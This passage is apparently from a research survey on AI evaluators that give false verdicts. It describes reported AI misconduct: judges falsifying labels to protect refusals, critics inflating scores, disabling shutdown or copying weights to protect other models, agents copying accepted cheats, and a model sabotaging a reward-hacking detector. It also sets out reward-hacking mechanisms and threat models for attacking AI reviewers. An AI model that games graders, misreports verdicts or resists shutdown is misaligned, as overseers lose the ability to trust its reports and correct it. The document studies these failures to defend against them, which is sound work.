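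Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found a weakness of this kind in training a model to grade mathematical proofs. The grader listed a proof's faults and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close the score was to a human expert's, plus a check on format, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing faults the proof didn't have. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built the system, therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the result.

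The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. But the second grader also gave these quality ratings, so some of the gain could come from critiques that it rated higher without their being better. The proofs that the system helped produce are better evidence. Human experts gave them 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition.

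### Critics paid to agree

A critic rewarded for agreeing with the eventual verdict has a different shortcut. If checking is difficult, it can do well by always giving the more common verdict. Suppose a share q of the work is good, and the critic earns 1 when it is right and 0 otherwise. Approving everything without looking at it earns q on average, and rejecting everything earns 1 − q.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) saw reward hacking when they trained a critic to judge competition programs, 85% of which were faulty. At first they rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it nearly stopped testing the programs, dropping from 4.9 tool calls per attempt to less than one. This reward favours rejecting everything when most programs are faulty. In most real projects, where good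 changes outnumber bad ones, it would favour approving everything.

Penalising false approvals more heavily is an obvious fix, but the right penalty depends on how often the work is good. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, consider a critic that gains 1 for a correct verdict, loses 1 for a false rejection and loses 1 + λ for a false approval. Approving unseen work then pays better than rejecting it whenever

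q > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ)

If 87% of the work is good, the penalty λ has to exceed about 11 to remove the incentive for blind approval, and it must grow as the generator improves. When Deng and colleagues tried a modest penalty, the share of the critic's approvals that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0% on their harder programs. But the share of good programs the critic approved fell from 76.7% to 62.9%, so they left the penalty out.

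Under the revised reward, a correct rejection earned only 0.05 by itself, and most of the remaining reward depended on a counterexample, an input that made the program fail. Rejecting everything without a counterexample would now earn about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.85 under the old reward. After training, the critic found working counterexamples for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%. Its verdicts were right 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4%, on a test set in which one program in three was correct. A critic can still earn the full reward for approving a correct program by guessing, because no single input can prove that a program is correct.

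Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured when this gap leads to false approvals. They gave small code critics a reward of b, without checking the verdict, for calling any program correct, and a reward of r for reporting a bug with a counterexample that worked. On a faulty program, a false approval always earns b, while an honest report earns pr on average, where p is the chance that the critic's counterexample works. Approval therefore earns more on average whenever pr is less than b. If the two rewards are equal, this is true of every faulty program where the critic is not certain to prove the bug.

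The experiments broadly followed this rule. When pr was 0.95 times b, two code models almost stopped reporting bugs. When it was twice b, they approved 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training. At three times b, they approved only 45% and 52%, so they called about half of the correct programs buggy. The rewards alone can't explain this, because the models were never rewarded for reporting a bug in a correct program. Bottman and Oblomkov say that training on faulty programs made the models more inclined to answer "buggy" in general. The researchers tried each setting only once per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both models changed in the same way.

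Deployed AI reviewers also endorse faults. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes one that praised the folder structure in a project's instruction file, even though the file referred to a folder that did not exist. A human reviewer had caught the error. Cases like this can't show whether the AI reviewer endorsed the fault because its training rewarded agreement or because it made a mistake.

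### Judges and generators trained together

If a judge and a generator learn from each other, they can settle on verdicts that bring both of them reward. The simplest case is a model that grades its own work and receives the grade as its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that such a model receives less than 1 if it grades imperfect work honestly, but can always receive 1 by giving itself a perfect grade. The models in the paper's experiments inflated their grades.

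Training a generator can damage a judge that shares its weights, even when judging earns no reward. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested this in an image generator that also scored its own pictures. The researchers prepared pairs of good and bad images before training and had the judge rank them at every stage. Its rankings got worse when it shared weights with the generator and did not change when its weights were frozen. The model's own scores also drifted further from outside judges' scores in all five runs with shared weights than in any of the five runs with a frozen judge.

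Some training systems give the judge little reason to stay accurate. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), one agent writes questions, another answers them and a judge scores both without knowing the right answers. Part of the judge's reward is for presenting its scores in a readable format, whether or not they are right.

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek alternated between training a proof grader and a proof writer, starting each round's writer from the latest grader. When they first had a writer produce a proof and assess it in one go, the writer tended to rate the proof as correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. They then based 24% of the writer's reward on how accurately it assessed its own proof. In the last two rounds, automated grading replaced human labels entirely. This could have let errors build up unnoticed, but the researchers checked the automated labels and found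 that they agreed well with expert judgment.

OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator share the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer consistently caught a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in the model's own code, and that the difference was greater when the reviewer had less reasoning time. This could be an early sign of shared blind spots, but the model's bugs may also just be harder to find.

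Agents can drift into approving each other's work even when their weights don't change. Luo and colleagues had two agents do separate tasks and check each other's work over ten rounds. An agent was allowed to approve only after reading its partner's full work log, but the logs were too long to send, so the agents should always have rejected the work. After each round, they learned whether their partner's work had been correct, and 87% of the time it had. An agent that followed the rules therefore kept learning that it had rejected correct work. It often wrote itself a note relaxing the rule, then began approving work it had not checked.

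Before any extra training, both agents approved without the logs in 65% of rounds. Luo and colleagues then trained the underlying model with a reward of −1 for approving without the log, 0 for rejecting without it, and 1 for a correct verdict based on the log. Mutual approval without the logs fell to 1%, and the agents still approved work when the log did arrive. The test used only ten sequences of tasks, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

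### Telling an exploited judge from a corrupted one

An operator who sees approvals rise during training needs to know whether the generator has improved, learned to exploit the judge or changed it. The image-generator experiment suggests testing this by setting aside work of known quality before training and having the judge score it at regular intervals during training. If those scores stay accurate while the judge's scores for new work rise faster than an independent measure of its quality, the generator has probably found a weakness in the judge. If the scores for the old work change, the judge's policy has changed.

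In the first situation, the operator can add the misleading outputs to the judge's training data, as Zhao and colleagues did, or base part of the reward on an independent check. A judge whose policy has changed needs a different reward, and possibly a return to its earlier weights. Teaching the judge more about the subject may not help. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov examined ten models that had learned to give the false verdict that earned the most reward. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could still separate true cases from false ones very well, so the models had kept the information they needed for a correct verdict but had stopped using it.

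### How one accepted cheat spreads

A judge that approves a cheat can also teach other agents to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, with about 20,000 agents in total. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the main results apply mostly to that model.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Agents in teams could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the check had accepted it.

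When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Some of this increase came from learning how the check worked, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

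Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. When a note in the record explained that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves as both permission and demonstration. A rejection withdraws the permission but leaves the code in the record for others to copy.

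An evaluator's error rate can therefore understate the harm it does. At one mistake in 172, a reviewer has an even chance of approving at least one of about 120 cheats, and that approval gives every agent that reads the record an example to follow. In the code-review pipeline, the merged cheat would be in the main code, where coding agents look for the project's conventions. A reviewer that consults earlier approvals might also start to accept similar cheats, although Vaid did not test that.

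Agents at Google DeepMind did something similar without a planted cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a flaw that made the automatic grader accept unproven statements as proved. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques. The group soon passed off all 34 remaining problems as solved.

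The spread of cheating has limits. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheats were not labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Every problem also had a test that honest code could not pass, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat.

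After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted. Timing therefore matters, and Vaid recommends running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, since agents can't copy what they don't see, but nobody has yet tested this in Vaid's set-up.

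## Evaluators with aims of their own

A badly designed reward can teach a judge to give false verdicts, but training can also give a judge preferences that nobody meant to reward. It may favour writing like its own, or change its verdict because of the effect on another model. The evidence ranges from a mild preference for familiar text to models sabotaging the tools meant to check them, and the more serious behaviours tend to appear in more artificial experiments.

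### Preference for its own work

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines it. It is awkward to measure, because a model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. One solution is to compare the model with other judges. If it picks its own answers in a share w of comparisons, and other judges pick those same answers in a share v, the bias is

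b = w − v

If a model chooses its own answer 60% of the time and other judges choose it 45% of the time, the model's measured bias is 15 points. This measure is only as reliable as the other judges. An unusually good judge could look biased because the others are wrong, and a real bias would be hidden if the other judges shared the model's tastes.

*UDA* (2025) reports that models' self-preference, measured against other judges, ranges from −38% to +90% on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions, and from −21% to +56% on a second dataset. A negative figure means that a model underrated its own answers. Showing the judges which model had written each answer made large models favour themselves less and small ones favour themselves more.

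*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them. The bias was relatively weak in GPT-4o and relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper also suggests that judges favour related models, because nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models showed a positive bias. This evidence is weak, since nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time if each pairing were equally likely to go either way.

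The bias may matter less where there are facts to check. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet objectively checkable instructions and found little or no self-preference. Revising a text is a different task from scoring it, so this doesn't contradict the other results. It suggests that a code reviewer would show more favouritism about design than about whether the tests pass.

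An evaluator can be biased without having an aim. A model may rate familiar phrasing highly because such text is more predictable to it, and it would do so even if nobody used the verdict. To show that an evaluator has an aim, researchers have to keep the work the same but change the consequences of the verdict, then see whether the verdict changes.

### Judges that know what a verdict will do

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models, which labelled 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts included a warning that the evaluated model would be retrained if it scored low, others that it would be shut down if it scored low, and others that it would be deployed to millions of users if it scored high.

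The judges became slightly more lenient in all three conditions. The paper reports that "unsafe" verdicts fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the condition, but averaging its detailed results over both safety datasets gives a drop of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The largest single shift, from 33.1% to 23.3% on borderline responses, occurred under the promise of deployment, although the abstract links it to the threats.

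Gupta and colleagues had expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, and they call the result a paradox. But a lenient verdict helps the evaluated model in all three conditions, so a judge that favoured the model would behave this way. A judge that reacts to any extra context might do the same, since the added text also announced a safety audit or a monitoring programme, while the baseline prompt was a single generic line. A condition in which a low score helped the model would have separated these explanations.

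They also report that one judge, a reasoning model, never mentioned the consequences in its reasoning across 4,560 judgments. They checked this with a keyword search that included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". It would be surprising if reasoning about harmful content never used either word, so the search may have missed some matches.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) included the missing condition in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and found a much larger effect. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction. In ten, the operator wanted help with an experiment designed to distress AI systems, and in the other eight, the operator wanted help with a system to surveil citizens. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant", no matter how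 admirable the refusal was.

One prompt explained that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would become negative examples in training, to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A second prompt gave the same explanation for transcripts labelled "compliant". A third did not explain how the labels would be used. The table shows how often Claude judges gave the false label in 90 attempts per case.

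| Judge | The true label would discourage refusals | No stated use for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

When the penalty fell on the false label instead, Mythos Preview gave that label 16.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 3.3%. The transcripts and the rubric were identical, so the stated use of the labels must have caused the difference. The judges' reasoning supports this explanation. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 described the labelling scheme as "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself".

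Some of the false labels have a more innocent explanation. The rubric did not define compliance, and judges sometimes counted a refusal as obedience to a higher rule set by Anthropic. A stricter rubric that ruled out this reading cut Mythos Preview's false labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it declined to choose. This is inconvenient, but an operator can see when a judge declines and can't tell a false label from a correct one just by looking at it.

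Lynch and colleagues then restored the original rubric and added a formal option to decline. The Claude judges mostly used it, but several still gave false labels, at rates from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. These false labels are the strongest evidence that judges had aims of their own, because they could have declined without misleading anyone.

The effect also appeared in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had an AI auditor run a whole simulated conversation and label it at the end. When the true label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.6 gave a false one in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the penalty was reversed, none of the three gave a false label.

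Judges from other developers did much better in the original test, giving false labels in 1.1% of attempts for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This is poor evidence that they are more reliable in general, because the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and the refusing model was always a Claude. The researchers did not search as hard for subjects that might sway the other judges.

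Many people would sympathise with a judge that protects a refusal to spy on dissidents. But an operator who used these labels to measure how often a model refuses would get a badly wrong answer, with no warning. A code reviewer with this disposition would probably judge most changes normally, since few raise a moral question. Its false verdicts would cluster around a few subjects, such as changes to another model's safety training.

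### Judges that protect other models from shutdown

In the Claude experiments, the false label protected a kind of behaviour. Potter and colleagues at Berkeley reported in 2026 that critics also protect particular models, and called this peer preservation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes critics that raised the scores of underperforming agents to keep them above a shutdown threshold. Some graded accurately when they believed people were watching but altered the scores otherwise. The prompts did not mention protecting other models.

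A supplement to the team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios. In one, the critic works for a fictional company and grades another agent's financial performance from A to C. The accounts show losses, which require a C, and an agent that gets a C is shut down. In another, the critic marks 20 answers by an agent that faces shutdown if its average falls below a threshold, usually 80%. The critic also has a memory file about 47 rounds of trust games it has supposedly played with the agent, which end in a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

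A generous critic might inflate grades whatever was at stake. The team therefore runs the same task without the shutdown policy and subtracts:

excess inflation = k₁/n₁ − k₀/n₀

Here k₁ is the number of inflated grades in n₁ runs with the policy, and k₀ is the number in n₀ runs without it. If a critic inflated 30 of 50 grades with the policy and 20 of 50 without it, the excess would be 20 percentage points.

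In other scenarios, the critic can do more than give a verdict. It can edit a settings file to disable the shutdown system, or copy the other model's weights to a different server before someone deletes them.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, ran five of the original models 50 times in each combination of scenario and relationship. Critics protected other agents whatever their history, and generally did so more when the history was good. The size of the effect replicated less consistently. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got results different from its published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model.

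The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected people about as much as they protected AI agents. "Peer preservation" may therefore be a misleading name for something closer to a reluctance to cause harm, like that of a teacher who rounds up a mark to save a student from expulsion. This is less alarming than loyalty among AI systems, but the critic's scores are just as inaccurate.

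More capable models may be less prone to protecting other agents. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did so less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. According to an AI classifier, Kimi K2.5's reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of the transcripts where it misbehaved, so ignorance of the rules does not explain those failures.

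### From cheating in training to sabotage

In all these experiments, the judge had something immediate to protect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) describes a broader change that began with reward hacking.

The researchers used extra training documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool that detects reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts.

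One proposed explanation is that if a model's earlier training associates cheating with dishonest characters, rewarding it for cheating may make it act more like such a character in general.

The model in the sabotage result was building an evaluator, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges that lie. It could still matter a great deal, because coding agents now write many of the tests and checkers that other agents have to pass. But we can infer little about ordinary training from the 12% rate, because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked.

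Standard safety training, based on chat-style conversations, made the model behave well in chat-style tests but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Three other measures worked better:

- preventing the cheating in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting

The last of these reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost whenever it could, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to break rules. In an earlier test of the method, Anthropic trained a model on examples of cheating with prompts that asked it to cheat, and the model did not learn to cheat.

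Not every model that thinks about its reward becomes broadly misaligned. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a researcher who had studied models that reason about how they are graded argued that those models did not show the wider misbehaviour that these findings would predict.

### A real disposition or a contrived scene

Lynch and colleagues call their results early warning signs. On this view, the experiments reveal dispositions that do little harm today, because most judges have narrow jobs and people check some of their work. The same dispositions could become serious once judges supervise most of the training of later models. If a research agent sabotaged a training run and the judge reviewing it shared the agent's objection, the people in charge might not hear about the sabotage or the objection.

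Sceptics reply that the models are responding to stories written to provoke them. The forum post *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* argues that many of the most alarming failures need odd goals or incentives unlike those in typical use. The critics in the Berkeley scenarios had no chance to ask for clarification and had just read a glowing account of the agent they were about to condemn. The researchers also adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so the published rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal work. Anthropic, whose 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* made such scenarios well known, conceded that they were artificial and that it knew of no real cases.

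That concession is out of date for agents in general. Anthropic has since reported real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and admits that its pre-release tests did not warn of misalignment this severe. *Peer preservation in LLMs* also cites an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and took unauthorised actions to help each other. The agents in these incidents were carrying out tasks, not acting as evaluators, but the incidents weaken the argument that such behaviour appears only in invented scenarios.

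Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes a position between the two. It attributes much of today's misbehaviour to a mix of drives and habits that did well in training, and doubts that the models have coherent hidden goals or intend sabotage. This account fits the evidence on judges fairly well, since they shift their verdicts in particular situations and nothing in these experiments suggests a long-term plan. The account also implies that a judge can be misaligned in the way that matters to its operator without anything like a strategy.

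Researchers can test the two main readings against each other by making the scenes more ordinary. If the scenes are responsible for the behaviour, it should then fade. The Berkeley team has begun to test this by using real company names, replacing the trust games with casual conversation, and pairing models from different developers. It also replaced the other model's weights with a customer database, to check whether the agent was acting out of loyalty to the other model or would rescue any valuable file out of caution.

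Agents also rescued weights in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two ordinary programs for running coding agents, with servers they could really log in to. But in 16 cases the agents inspected the weight file and found that it was almost entirely zeros, and in two of those they also found the script that faked its size. The team noticed no major change in behaviour as a result.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so artificial scenarios can hide a disposition as well as exaggerate it. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test. The model's blackmail rate in an older scenario then rose from 0% to about 7%.

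The most direct evidence would come from judges at work. An operator could mix cases with known answers into a judge's normal workload, half of them cases where an honest verdict would count against another model. A disposition to protect other models should produce more errors in that half. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of the ordinary cases and 10% of the others. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about

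n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases of each kind, or roughly 430. That is feasible for a judge that handles thousands of cases a day. Making the two halves equally difficult would be harder.

### How far alignment training carries over

If these dispositions are real, developers need training that removes them even in situations nobody has tested. The results so far are mixed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising a person is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but did not improve the results of separate audits.

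Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that explanations can matter as much as examples. They trained models on documents discussing the principles the models should follow, then gave them identical alignment training. Models whose documents discussed different principles could end up with different values.

According to Anthropic's summary of the *Teaching Claude Why* research, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both newer than Haiku 4.5, gave false labels in 62.2% and 82.2% of attempts as judges, so good behaviour as an agent had not made them honest evaluators. The training may even have contributed to the false labels, because the models had learned to value refusals of harmful requests and mislabelled to protect those refusals.

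The replication of the peer-preservation study found a similar problem in a small open model, OLMo 3 7B. The model's combined rate of misbehaviour barely changed across three stages of training (16.3%, 17.5%, then 15.1%). By the end, however, it copied weights less often but more often behaved differently when unmonitored. A developer who had tested only for copied weights would have thought the training had worked. The replication compared training stages in only this one model, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

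### No confirmed case in deployment

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a deployed evaluator that falsified verdicts to serve an aim of its own. The closest case is a Sonnet 4.6 judge that mislabelled transcripts in which Claude models stopped or delayed experiments that would have distressed fictional AI systems. Lynch and colleagues first suspected the problem while reviewing the results of their own audits, and the controlled tests came later. The judge was doing real research work, but the events it judged were simulated.

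The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a judge that protects certain behaviour will still be right about most other things, and its false verdicts will look like ordinary mistakes. An operator who noticed a pattern could also misidentify the cause, since a rule planted in the judge's memory can produce the same errors.

Operators can reduce the risk by not telling a judge how they will use its verdicts, but Claude judges still gave 19% to 39% false labels when the prompt did not state a use. That prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline. Deleting that line as well made a significant difference to only one of the four models tested, Opus 4.7, whose rate fell from 25.6% to 8.9%. A precise rubric and a formal way to decline reduced the risk more. An operator can check for any remaining effect by giving the judge the same cases twice with the stated consequences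 reversed.

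## Ranking the pathways with threat-modelling methods

An evaluator can turn against its users in seven ways. Five need an attacker, who can (1) put misleading text in the work being evaluated, (2) take over an evaluator that has tools, (3) poison the sources it consults, (4) compromise its supplier or forge its verdicts, or (5) plant a backdoor in its training. The other two arise from ordinary training, which can reward bad judgment or give the evaluator aims of its own. Operators can't defend equally well against all seven, so they need to know which are most likely and which would do the most harm.

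Security engineers answer such questions with threat modelling, in which they map a system, list what could go wrong at each point and rank the threats. The example is again the code-review pipeline, in which a coding agent writes changes, an AI reviewer judges them and a merge rule counts the reviewer's approval. In this example, the project is public, so anyone can submit a change.

### Where data crosses a trust boundary

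The map shows what passes between the parts of the system. It also marks the trust boundaries, where data moves from something one party controls to something another party relies on. The example has six main flows:

- Contributors and the coding agent send changes and descriptions to the reviewer.
- The project sends the reviewer its instructions.
- Tools, document stores and the reviewer's memory send it evidence.
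- The supplier sends updates to the reviewer's software and model.
- The reviewer sends comments to the coding agent and a verdict to the merge rule.
- The merge rule sends the change into the main code, and from there to users.

The first flow crosses the most exposed boundary, since the sender may be a stranger. The second flow's boundary is just as exposed if the reviewer loads its instructions from the branch under review.

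Bappy and colleagues describe two boundaries that ordinary software diagrams tend to miss. One lies between instructions and material, where prompt injection gets in.

The other boundary separates the plan from what the agents do. The operator may expect the reviewer to run the tests before approving, but the merge rule checks only for the approval. In 56 of the 147 recorded runs that Bappy and colleagues examined, an agent finished early without completing its plan, even though nobody was attacking it. A merge rule that also required the test results, sent directly from the machine that ran them, would close part of this gap.

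### STRIDE

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999 as a checklist of six ways an attacker can harm a system. An engineer checks each part of the map against the list. The table applies the list to the reviewer and its verdicts.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An attacker sends an approval from the reviewer's account |
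| Tampering | Altering data or software without permission | An attacker changes the reviewer's notes, tools or code |
| Repudiation | Acting in a way that one can later deny | An agent approves a change through an employee's account, and no record shows who decided |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | The reviewer posts a secret key in a public comment |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | A flood of pull requests uses up the reviewer's budget, or it rejects every good change |
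| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one was not given | A stranger's text gets the reviewer to change the code with its own credentials |

The list works well for forged verdicts, breached suppliers and hijacked reviewers, which resemble attacks on ordinary software. It also covers harms other than a false approval, such as a leaked key.

A misleading description is harder to classify, because its author has permission to write it, uses their own account and alters nobody else's data. The nearest category is elevation of privilege, since the author gains some of the reviewer's power to decide. Reward hacking and learned aims fit nowhere, because every STRIDE category describes something an attacker does. Even a thorough threat model based on STRIDE alone could therefore miss two of the seven routes.

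### An attack tree for a false approval

An attack tree, a method the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. Here the goal is to get the pipeline to approve a harmful change. Any one of the branches below is enough to achieve it, but the attacker must meet every condition listed in that branch.

- The reviewer approves the change.
  - It makes an ordinary mistake.
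  - Text in the pull request misleads or redirects it.
  - A tool, document or memory misleads it. The attacker has to plant the false item, the reviewer has to consult it for this change, and the reviewer has to believe it.
  - Its model has a backdoor. Poisoned examples have to enter the training data, the backdoor has to survive later training, and the change has to contain the trigger.
  - Its training rewarded it for approving changes like this one.
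  - It has an aim that this approval serves.
- Somebody else produces the approval.
  - An attacker controls the supplier's software or service.
  - An attacker uses stolen credentials, perhaps taken from a hijacked reviewer.

Engineers can estimate the effort each item takes an attacker. They add the estimates where an attacker needs every condition and take the lowest where any one branch is enough. Suppose writing a misleading description and revising it three times takes two hours. An outside contributor who wanted to plant a backdoor through 200 good changes, at an hour each, would need 200 hours and then have to wait for the project to train a new reviewer. Few attackers would choose the backdoor while the description still worked.

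Relying on the reviewer's ordinary mistakes takes even less effort, because the attacker only has to submit the harmful change and hope it gets through. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 5% of the flaws in Thornton's short test programs with no deception involved. A route therefore adds risk only to the extent that it gets harmful changes past the reviewer more often than ordinary mistakes do, and the reviewer will still make those mistakes even if the operator blocks every form of manipulation.

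The tree also shows what a defence achieves. If the operator hides descriptions from the reviewer, the attacker moves to the next easiest branch, so the benefit is the extra effort that branch requires. This reasoning does not apply to reward hacking or learned aims, because they involve no attacker. For those branches an engineer needs a failure rate, as for a faulty machine part. Those branches also need a source for the harmful change, such as an error by the coding agent.

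### What the agent-specific schemes add

STRIDE and attack trees are older than language models, and several organisations have since published schemes for AI agents. One is the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025), a non-profit that issues security guidance, compiled with more than 100 contributors. It covers most of the attacks in the tree, including goal hijacking, supply-chain weaknesses, memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents. It also covers two problems that the tree leaves out: failures that cascade from one agent to the next, and people who approve harmful actions because an agent explained them confidently.

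The tenth entry in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), "Rogue Agents", comes closest to describing a misaligned judge. It covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Its example is a failure by Replit's coding agent, which was carrying out a task rather than judging one. The list has no separate entry for an evaluator that gives false verdicts because of its own aims.

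MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the wider ecosystem of tools and other agents

An AI reviewer fits most naturally in Layer 5, but it also depends on the other layers because it is an agent with its own model, data and tools. The scheme is therefore useful for finding hidden connections. If a project's two reviewers use the same model and the same tool server, they share Layers 1 and 7, and one fault can affect both. The scheme is less useful for false verdicts. When OWASP matched its own list of ten core agent risks to the layers, it linked Layer 5 to untraceable actions and cascading failures, but none of the ten risks is a misaligned judge.

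MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Since 2025, MITRE has marked each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that the technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" that it has been shown on realistic systems, and "Realized" that attackers have used it.

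The marks help distinguish attacks that look alike. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) marks tool poisoning as a whole as "Realized", but that mark depends on tools containing malicious code, such as an email tool that secretly copied messages to an outsider. It marks malicious tool descriptions as only "Demonstrated". A tool that deliberately returns a deceptive result, the version most relevant to a judge, is only "Feasible".

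Marks can also lag behind events. The July version marks memory poisoning as "Demonstrated", although Microsoft had reported in February that 31 companies were trying it on real assistants. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so the lag may shrink.

ATLAS has no category for a misaligned judge because it organises everything around an attacker. It groups techniques under 16 tactics, or goals, and the description of each begins with what "the adversary" is trying to do.

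### What a severity score can and can't rank

OWASP also has a scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, AIVSS. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates to March. It starts from B, the flaw's score on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. It then adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

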